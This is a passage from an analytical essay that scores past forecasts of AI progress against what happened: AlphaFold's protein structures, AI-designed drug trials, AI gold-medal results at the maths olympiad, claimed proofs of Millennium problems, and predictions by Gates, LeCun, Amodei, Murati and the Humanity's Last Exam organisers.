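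AlQuraishi had thought another leap was unlikely. In 2018 he warned that people were leaving CASP13 a little too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. He later explained his error by distinguishing engineering problems, where experts know what has to be done and can estimate the effort, from scientific problems, where nobody knows the route and a solution may take a year or a century. If he is right, experts in protein structure could not have reliably predicted the date before somebody had found the method.

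### The promise of 100 million structures

In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory launched a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures. DeepMind said in the launch announcement that it planned to expand the database "in the coming months" to over 100 million structures, covering almost every sequenced protein known to science. The laboratory's bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, used nearly identical wording in *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. This commitment was easier to check than DeepMind's previous one, but it was a plan for a system that already worked, so it is weak evidence of anyone's ability to foresee a breakthrough.

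On 28 July 2022, Google DeepMind (2022) announced the release of structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. Callaway (2022), in *‘The entire protein universe’*, put the total at around 200 million, from 1 million species, so DeepMind delivered about twice as many structures as it had promised.

The doubling may partly reflect a change in what was counted. AIhub's *DeepMind and EMBL release database of predicted protein structures* (2021) said the original 100 million referred to UniRef90, a catalogue that groups proteins whose sequences are at least 90% identical. If so, many of the additional structures belong to close relatives of proteins the plan already covered.

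DeepMind exceeded the number it promised but was probably slower than "the coming months" implied. The expansion took a year, and almost all of it came in the 2022 release. Just before that release, the database held nearly 1 million structures, according to Pell in *Protein-folding AI heralds new era in digital biology*. Future Timeline (2021) reported a goal of 100 million by the end of 2021, which would make DeepMind about seven months late. But neither official announcement contains that deadline, and a secondary website is weak evidence for it.

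### What "solved" left out

People use "protein folding" for several different problems. AlQuraishi lists five:

- the shape of a single domain, which is a compact unit within a protein
- the shape of a whole protein chain
- the shape of a complex of several chains
- the different shapes that one protein can take
- the path a chain follows as it folds

AlphaFold 2 could usually predict the structures of domains and whole chains if it had related sequences to compare. IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* points out that CASP14 did not test it on protein complexes. AlQuraishi thought that predicting complexes, and possibly alternative shapes, had become an engineering problem. He considered the path by which a protein folds a separate scientific problem that might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

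Later systems have made the most progress on complexes. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. WIRED's *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It’s Still Evolving* reports that the model also produces "structural hallucinations", in which it predicts a definite shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape.

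In February 2026 Isomorphic published results for a newer system, IsoDDE. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–drug combinations least like those in the training data, and makes 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that these results are self-reported and that nobody has independently replicated them. If the protein–drug result is correct, AlphaFold 3 must have failed on more than half of those combinations, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

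Both systems predict the finished structure, not how a chain folds into it, and IsoDDE also estimates how tightly molecules bind. Hassabis's 2016 remark has therefore come true by CASP's criterion, but it would remain unresolved if "protein folding" meant the process itself. AlQuraishi's four-year forecast doesn't have this ambiguity because he attached a score to it.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

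Hassabis did name a date for the next step. He founded Isomorphic in 2021 to design drugs with the help of AlphaFold's successors. Speaking about its progress at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 (date from PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO*, 2025), he said that "we'll hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of that year, and added "That's the plan," according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*.

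The word "hopefully" makes this weaker than a flat prediction, but it still includes a specific ability and a deadline. In July 2025, Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that human trials were still the next big milestone. No human trial had begun by the end of the year. On 20 January 2026, again in Davos, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*.

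Four months later, he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in the original forecast and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun (Quartz, 2026). Pre-clinical trials test a drug in the laboratory and in animals before it is tested in people. The explanation is possible, but it came sixteen months after the forecast and nearly five months after the deadline, and Murdoch's interview shows that the company was publicly discussing human trials in the meantime. The forecast should be scored on its original wording, because almost any forecast can be rescued if the forecaster can change the resolution criterion after the deadline.

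The forecast failed as worded. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive pre-clinical results and described its first programmes as heading "towards clinical trials". By then the timing error had reached +0.9 years and was still growing.

Hassabis said "we" and was talking about Isomorphic, so the natural criterion for his forecast is the company's own first human trial. If any company's drug counted, he would have been predicting something that had already happened, because other companies already had drugs in human trials that they described as AI-designed. The label "AI-designed" is also disputed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists zasocitinib as the candidate closest to approval in the United States, but the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

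AlphaFold's success left other obstacles between a protein structure and a clinical trial. AlQuraishi had pointed out in 2018 that designing a small-molecule drug requires an accuracy of about 1 ångström in the pocket where it binds, while GDT measures the whole protein and can hide local errors. Even a perfect structure doesn't show whether a molecule is safe. DeepMind could test AlphaFold 2 on about 50 new proteins and see the results the same morning, but a drug company has to wait for safety studies and then apply to a regulator before treating its first volunteer. According to The Pharma Letter, Isomorphic had several candidates in such studies in 2026 and still expected to file its first application and begin human testing by the end of the year. If it does, Hassabis's original forecast will have been up to a year too optimistic.

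## How early did AI reach gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics?

AI systems first reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students held every July, in 2025. In early 2022, two prominent forecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8% and 16%. One of the researchers behind OpenAI's gold-medal-level result had also thought it very unlikely.

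### Scores and proofs

Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. The score needed for gold depends on how hard that year's problems are. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, when 55 of the 666 contestants won gold, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

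Contestants have to prove their answers, and graders decide whether each proof works and how much credit an incomplete one deserves. vEnhance (2025), who has worked as a grader (the IMO calls them coordinators), explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam.

AI systems have taken the exam in two ways. Some write proofs in ordinary language, as students do, and people grade them. Others write formal proofs in a programming language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. A formal proof that passes doesn't need grading, but someone must first state the problem in Lean, and a mistake there can turn it into a different, easier problem.

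### From silver to full marks

| Year | System | Points | Gold cutoff | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians working with DeepMind |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, Google DeepMind | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model, OpenAI | 35 | 35 | Former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Celia, Huawei | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
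| 2026 | dots-note-3.0, Xiaohongshu | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to the company |

In 2024, DeepMind's systems had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took two to three days to solve four of them, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs under the IMO's rules.

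A year later both companies used language models that read the official problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the exam's time limit. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. The two models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

The 2025 results differ mainly in who vouched for them. OpenAI relied on former medallists to vouch for its score, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*, and announced it right after the closing ceremony. DeepMind waited until the following Monday and published a confirmation from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, which Dawn (2025) quotes. According to Willison, Hassabis called DeepMind's result the first official gold-level grading of an AI system.

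Some people close to the contest objected to the word "official". The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official results "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is not the same as submitting them through the contest's own channels, and argues that an arbiter outside the companies should set the test conditions. These are good reasons not to say that an AI "won a medal", but weaker reasons to doubt the scores, since Dolinar confirmed DeepMind's score and OpenAI published its model's solutions.

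In 2026 the organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished and set a deadline for the answers. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social-media company known in English as RedNote, said the rules banned hints, edits and choosing among several of the model's solutions. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the company with the first perfect score by an AI, while The Straits Times lists Huawei alongside it. Only seven students had perfect scores. Both companies reported their own scores, and Asharq Al-Awsat notes that neither has published enough detail to compare computing power or the number of attempts.

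The investor Deedy Das also reported 42 points for four other models, including one from Anthropic. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude graded those answers, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), so these scores are much weaker evidence.

Medals are a rough measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Epoch attributes this to bad luck with the problems. DeepMind had missed gold by one point in 2024, though with far more time than a student gets. The date of the first gold therefore depended partly on which problems came up, so a forecast error of a year in either direction means little.

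### Who expected a gold medal?

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold, he recalled that his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him in 2021 to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with short answers, and thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to his posts in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The best score when he made the forecast was about 7%. Google's model Minerva reached about 50% in June 2022, so AI passed Wei's predicted level at least three years early.

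Wei was a graduate student at the time, and so an outside forecaster, although people often cite this as a case of an OpenAI researcher underestimating AI. He made no forecast about the IMO in that exercise. MATH requires only a correct final answer, so a 30% score there can't be converted into a date for IMO gold.

His later expectation is more direct evidence that the industry underestimated its progress. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls that a colleague asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would get IMO gold, and that he thought it "really unlikely in 2025". He was speaking from memory and gave no probability, but he had no obvious reason to invent a mistake. Even a member of the winning team, then, had not expected to succeed so soon.

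Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky left a better record because they published their probabilities before the event. Both count as outside forecasters. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded after leaving OpenAI, and Yudkowsky worked at another non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

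They bet reputation instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Christiano conceded in 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast had been closer, but he had given AI only a 16% chance of winning gold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and domain experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

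One reader of Christiano's post gave a higher probability, 30%. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%, though he had no survey to support this. An online prediction market on the question stood at 58% soon after it opened, before a single trader pushed it down to 40%. If the second reader was right, the industry was less surprised than the published probabilities suggest.

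Much of Christiano's reasoning held up. He expected AI to fail on the hardest olympiad problems, but thought that over four yearly attempts a system might get an easy set and score enough points for gold on the other problems. He therefore gave only a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025. No system is known to have solved the sixth problem under exam conditions that year, which is consistent with his forecast. The perfect scores came one year after his deadline.

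The bet could have gone the other way on a technicality. Its terms included conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI contest that required developers to release their program publicly before the exam, and OpenAI and DeepMind had both used unreleased models. Yudkowsky had anticipated this and said he was predicting that the capability would exist, whether or not anyone released it. The two men had also alternated between "before the 2025 IMO" and "by the end of 2025", as Christiano acknowledged in a comment on the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

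### Dates from people who ran laboratories

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included IMO gold as a target in slides he showed investors at Sequoia Capital in 2021, four years before OpenAI achieved it. Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, remembers thinking that it seemed "really far away". No record suggests that Altman or Hassabis gave a year for reaching it.

Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim run Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. In a video interview, one asked the other when they would win the IMO, and the answer was 2025 or "maybe 2024". They also discussed the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They guessed 2028 or 2029 for solving one of these in general, but thought that the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, might be solved in 2026. For the Riemann Hypothesis, about the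 distribution of prime numbers, they said "maybe 2029".

These guesses did remarkably well. AI reached gold level in 2025. OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, and a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November:

timing error = 2026 − 2029 = −3 years

The source is poor, however. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* is a page of personal notes with an automatic transcript that turns "Navier–Stokes" into "Not via Stokes" and doesn't separate the speakers. It gives no clear date for the conversation, although a guess of 2024 can hardly have been made after that year. The men were also bantering, and several of their answers start with "maybe" or "might". Still, the interview is the only known case of company leaders predicting when AI would reach IMO gold.

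Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who was working on AI for mathematics at Google, also expected the change. Fortune (2026) recalled his warning from about five years earlier in its report that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. A warning alone can't be scored as a prediction, and any test of human-level mathematics would need particular care, because AI had earned full marks on an olympiad paper while still doing badly on research. In July 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat cited a study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems.

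### Altman's forecast for 2026

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. He gave no criterion for judging whether the prediction came true. An easy one would be a correct, previously unknown result, and a harder one would be an idea that experts can understand and apply to other problems.

Benchmark scores don't show whether either criterion has been met. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was far beyond AI when Altman wrote. The best model scored about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a model could get full marks without discovering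 anything.

OpenAI's first claim of a discovery was mistaken. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of its managers, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The episode suggests that OpenAI had no comparable discovery four months after Altman's essay, so his statement was probably a forecast rather than a hint about a result he had already seen.

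In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten small research problems whose solutions they had never published. They found that publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI believed at least six of its own attempts were likely to be right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The company had also worked with human experts, although the rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

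Results then came faster. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem a language model had resolved. The Navier–Stokes problem followed on 8 September, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results.

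OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the problems it gave its model for the October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published 372 of them and claimed full solutions to 63% of those, or about 234. Altman had predicted that such systems would arrive, not that they would succeed most of the time, so even a much lower rate would satisfy his forecast.

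### Which results have outsiders checked?

The Riemann Hypothesis has had the most thorough check. It states that a certain function, which encodes how the primes are spaced, takes the value zero only at points in a known pattern or on one particular line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released a Lean proof of 17 million lines that he had produced with Claude. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

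- The Lean version of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement, as two independent comparison tools confirmed.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

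The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay doesn't indicate that anyone has found an error.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution also came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is therefore much better supported than the written one.

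OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first half of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between subatomic particles, by proving that the theory makes mathematical sense. Five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had chosen the physicists, and they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which the company had not published. But the physicists published the Lean code, so others can now repeat that part of the check.

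Most of the October results still lack a comparable check. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check corresponds to the first of the four tests that the Riemann proof passed, and even a flawless proof would fail it if it proved the wrong statement. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

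Reports disagree on whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that it had, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* found no endorsement. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, supports the second account, since it credits the group only with advice on how to release the papers.

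One of the most prominent of these results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties, but he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article.

### Did the systems find insights?

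Altman's forecast came true on time by the easy criterion. The Riemann proof alone would be enough to meet it, and because a competitor produced the proof and volunteers checked it, the verdict does not depend on OpenAI's self-reported results. The proof also came much earlier than some leading mathematicians had thought likely. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI.

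It is harder to establish how much of the work the systems did alone. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but he and Claude had worked together for months. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that nearly all of its October papers came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

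The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the allegation were true, the solution could be correct but rest on ideas that were not the model's own.

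The forecast remains open by the harder criterion. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that one could check the solution but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. Mathematicians will need months to find out whether the proof also contains new ideas they can use elsewhere.

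A bet by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, comes closer to this standard than Altman's wording does. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, without human help and at a similar cost to human experts, papers that he judged as good as the best few of 2025. He offered odds of three to one, which would be fair if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. By February 2026, before the unit distance result or any of the Millennium claims, he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

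## Did industry figures underestimate language models?

Litt and Wei both underestimated how fast language models would improve. Of five statements by people who worked at or close to AI companies, those by Bill Gates and Yann LeCun also underestimated progress. Those by Dario Amodei, Mira Murati and the organisers of a test called Humanity's Last Exam came closer to what happened, as far as anyone can tell.

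A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Nobody programs it to do biology or law, so it is hard to know in advance when it will be able to.

### Gates and the biology exam

In mid-2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. GeekWire reported that OpenAI was not to train the model specifically for the questions. Gates picked biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the work to take two or three years, according to his essay, reprinted by SHRM as *The Age of AI has Begun*. That September, he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice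 questions right. It then wrote what he called "outstanding answers" to six open-ended questions, as quoted in Zee News' *‘The Age of AI Has Begun’*.

The date of the pass is the obvious measure. Two to three years from mid-2022 is mid-2024 to mid-2025:

timing error = September 2022 − (mid-2024 to mid-2025) ≈ −1.8 to −2.8 years

Gates published the essay on 21 March 2023, the same date as Prakash's report, *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'* (2023). He was writing six months after the demonstration, so his estimate is a recollection and not a dated forecast. Like AlQuraishi's recollection, it makes the forecaster look wrong, but it also makes a better story about OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020, so he counts as an outside forecaster, even though he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. No one at OpenAI seems to have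 recorded how long the team expected to need.

The main objection is that the exam was easier for language models than Gates realised. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists AP Biology scores of 5, the top mark, for GPT-4 and 4 for the older GPT-3.5. A 3 is normally a pass. OpenAI has said that it finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022, before Gates issued his challenge. The report may have used a later version of GPT-3.5, but a model that could pass may already have existed. If so, Gates underestimated what language models could do at the time, and his error is weak evidence of how fast they improved.

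OpenAI describes giving GPT-4 the exam questions as prompts, with images where a question needed them, so search engines and other tools don't affect the verdict. The model scored 5 in biology even without the images. OpenAI did not train it specifically for the exams. The company found that a minority of the questions were in the training data, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. This satisfies Gates's condition, although OpenAI reported the result itself.

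Gates's choice of subject mattered a lot. GPT-4 scored only 2 in AP English Literature, the same as GPT-3.5. If he had picked that exam, he would still have been waiting for a pass when he published his essay.

### LeCun and the object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, underestimated what language models could learn from text. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table: if someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. He argued that no text explains this because everybody already knows it, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. He thought machines could learn such things in other ways, and that YouTube probably had enough video for a machine to learn how to be a cat.

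The claim that a model trained only on text will never learn simple physical facts has no date, so it has no timing error. A text-only model that correctly answers new questions about such facts would disprove it. Web search would invalidate the test, because the claim is about what a model can learn from its training.

The evidence supported LeCun for about a year. In early 2023 he held up a sheet of paper and predicted that ChatGPT would not know what would happen if he let go with one hand. According to *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer To Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), ChatGPT said the sheet would tilt towards the hand that had let go, but the sheet moved towards the hand still holding it.

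Other results were evidence against LeCun's view. On the HellaSwag benchmark, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday event. OpenAI reported 85.5% for GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, and 95.3% for GPT-4, which could also process images. Later chatbots also answer the table question correctly, so LeCun was too pessimistic about at least the fact he had chosen.

LeCun's general claim is harder to refute. A model may pick the right ending on HellaSwag because that ending sounds most like ordinary writing. LeCun's examples also stopped being good tests once he used them in public, because doing so created the text he had said did not exist. A fair test would need new questions and a powerful model with no training on images, but the leading companies now train their models on images too.

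LeCun also expects more from AI than correct answers. After ChatGPT's release, he pointed out that an AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes, Business Insider reported. A language model without a body can't do that, whatever it has learned from text. In March 2024, he still held that children's early learning about the world has nothing to do with language, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

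LeCun had long argued for training models to predict parts of their own data, which is how language models learn, but he had worked on predicting video and had not expected the method to succeed mainly with text. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he said he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction "works so well for text". This is a clear admission that he had underestimated language models, though he did not say when he had expected them to reach any particular level.

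### An hour of conversation

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. For a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" even after an hour or so of conversation, he said "that could happen in two or three years", which meant between August 2025 and August 2026. His forecast assumed that neither companies nor governments would slow development for safety reasons. He also warned that such a model might still be unable to take over AI research or change how the economy works.

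The test that best fits Amodei's words would be a blind one in which judges talk for an hour with a model and for an hour with an educated person, then say which was which. No published test of that length seems to exist. Alan Turing imagined five minutes of questioning when he proposed his imitation game in 1950, and later experiments have often been about as short. In 2023, Amodei said that models failed to correct their errors and could not carry out extended tasks, and five minutes may not expose those weaknesses.

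Amodei predicted that a model would sound educated "across the board". It is unknown whether one did by the due date, with or without tools, but models had clearly passed the educated person in some subjects by then. In the interview, he said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems, and two years later they reached gold-medal level at the math olympiad. That result covers only one subject, so it can't establish that his prediction was met.

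Even a proper blind test would partly measure the wrong thing. Judges can spot a model when its answers show more knowledge than a person would have, and web search would make this problem worse. A model can also pass by imitating a person's hesitations and mistakes, which has little to do with education.

In a second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which Patel dated to three years after the first, Amodei said that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is wide for a forecast of two or three years. He added that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

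Amodei had also been wrong before, by his own account. When he first looked at GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it had grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether making models bigger was still the best way to improve them. He had overestimated GPT-3 and underestimated how much models would continue to improve as they got bigger.

### Murati's year and a half

Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, as Digital Trends reported, and expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When the interviewer asked her to be more precise, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. That would be December 2025. The college's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira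 Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), gives only "coming years".

A column in the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2024) complained that "PhD-level" apparently meant a higher score on a set of 448 "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions. The description matches GPQA, a benchmark of biology, physics and chemistry questions that most people outside the field get wrong even when they can search the web. The test is narrow, but it allows a direct comparison with people with PhDs.

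OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its model o1 had outscored such experts on the hardest part of GPQA without using tools. By this measure the ability arrived early:

timing error = September 2024 − December 2025 ≈ −1.25 years

By November 2025 Google was reporting scores above 90%, also without tools. But o1 came out only three months after Murati's interview. She presumably knew how well OpenAI's unreleased models were doing, so her statement may have been partly a hint.

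The columnist's objection is still a good one, because people earn a PhD by doing original research, and GPQA requires none. In February 2026, two months after the prediction was due, publicly available models solved only two of the ten small research problems in First Proof. Judged by original research, Murati was too optimistic, at least about mathematics.

The phrase "specific tasks" can also be read in a way that makes the forecast much easier to meet. If predicting the protein structure that Lupas had been unable to determine counts as a specific task at PhD level, AlphaFold 2 had met that standard more than three years before Murati made her forecast.

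### Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark and said it was "plausible" that models would exceed 50% on it by the end of that year. The benchmark's organisers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, so this was only partly an industry forecast.

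Humanity's Last Exam was created because leading models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, 14% include an image, and the answers are simple enough for another model to grade. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes.

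The organisers first put every proposed question to several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. On the final exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The models were also badly overconfident. Phan and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in every answer and found calibration errors above 70 percentage points for all of them.

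The best measure of the forecast is the highest accuracy on the full exam by 31 December 2025. Scores without tools are the natural comparison because the organisers had tested models that way. In November 2025 Google reported 41.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think without tools, nine points below the forecast's 50% threshold.

Models using tools came very close to 50%. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the questions without images, but only 44.4% on the full exam. In December OpenAI reported 50.0% on the full exam for GPT-5.2 Pro, which could search the web and run code. Phan and colleagues had written "exceed 50%", so even this score fell just short. All these results are self-reported.

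The word "plausible" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because it could reasonably describe an event with a 30% chance, which usually doesn't happen. The forecast can therefore be credited with the right order of magnitude but not counted as a hit. If it was for 50% without tools, it was slightly too optimistic.

The organisers removed questions that existing models could answer, so the low scores at launch were partly by design. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 30% of the proposed questions, but not the same 30%. If the organisers remove every question the first model gets right, it will score about zero on the rest, while the second may still score about 30%. Some of the rise from 3% to 41% could come from this effect. The filter also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answered them correctly would have been marked wrong, and reviewers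 had to catch these errors.

Tool use adds another difficulty, because the organisers published the 2,500 questions and a model with web access may find the answers. They kept a private set of questions to detect models that do well only on the public ones. Even a high score achieved without seeing the answers would demonstrate expert-level performance only on questions with known, checkable answers. Phan and colleagues stated that such a score would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research.

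### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results

None of these forecasters published a calculation. OpenAI published one for GPT-4, but it predicted how well the model would perform once trained, not when it would arrive.

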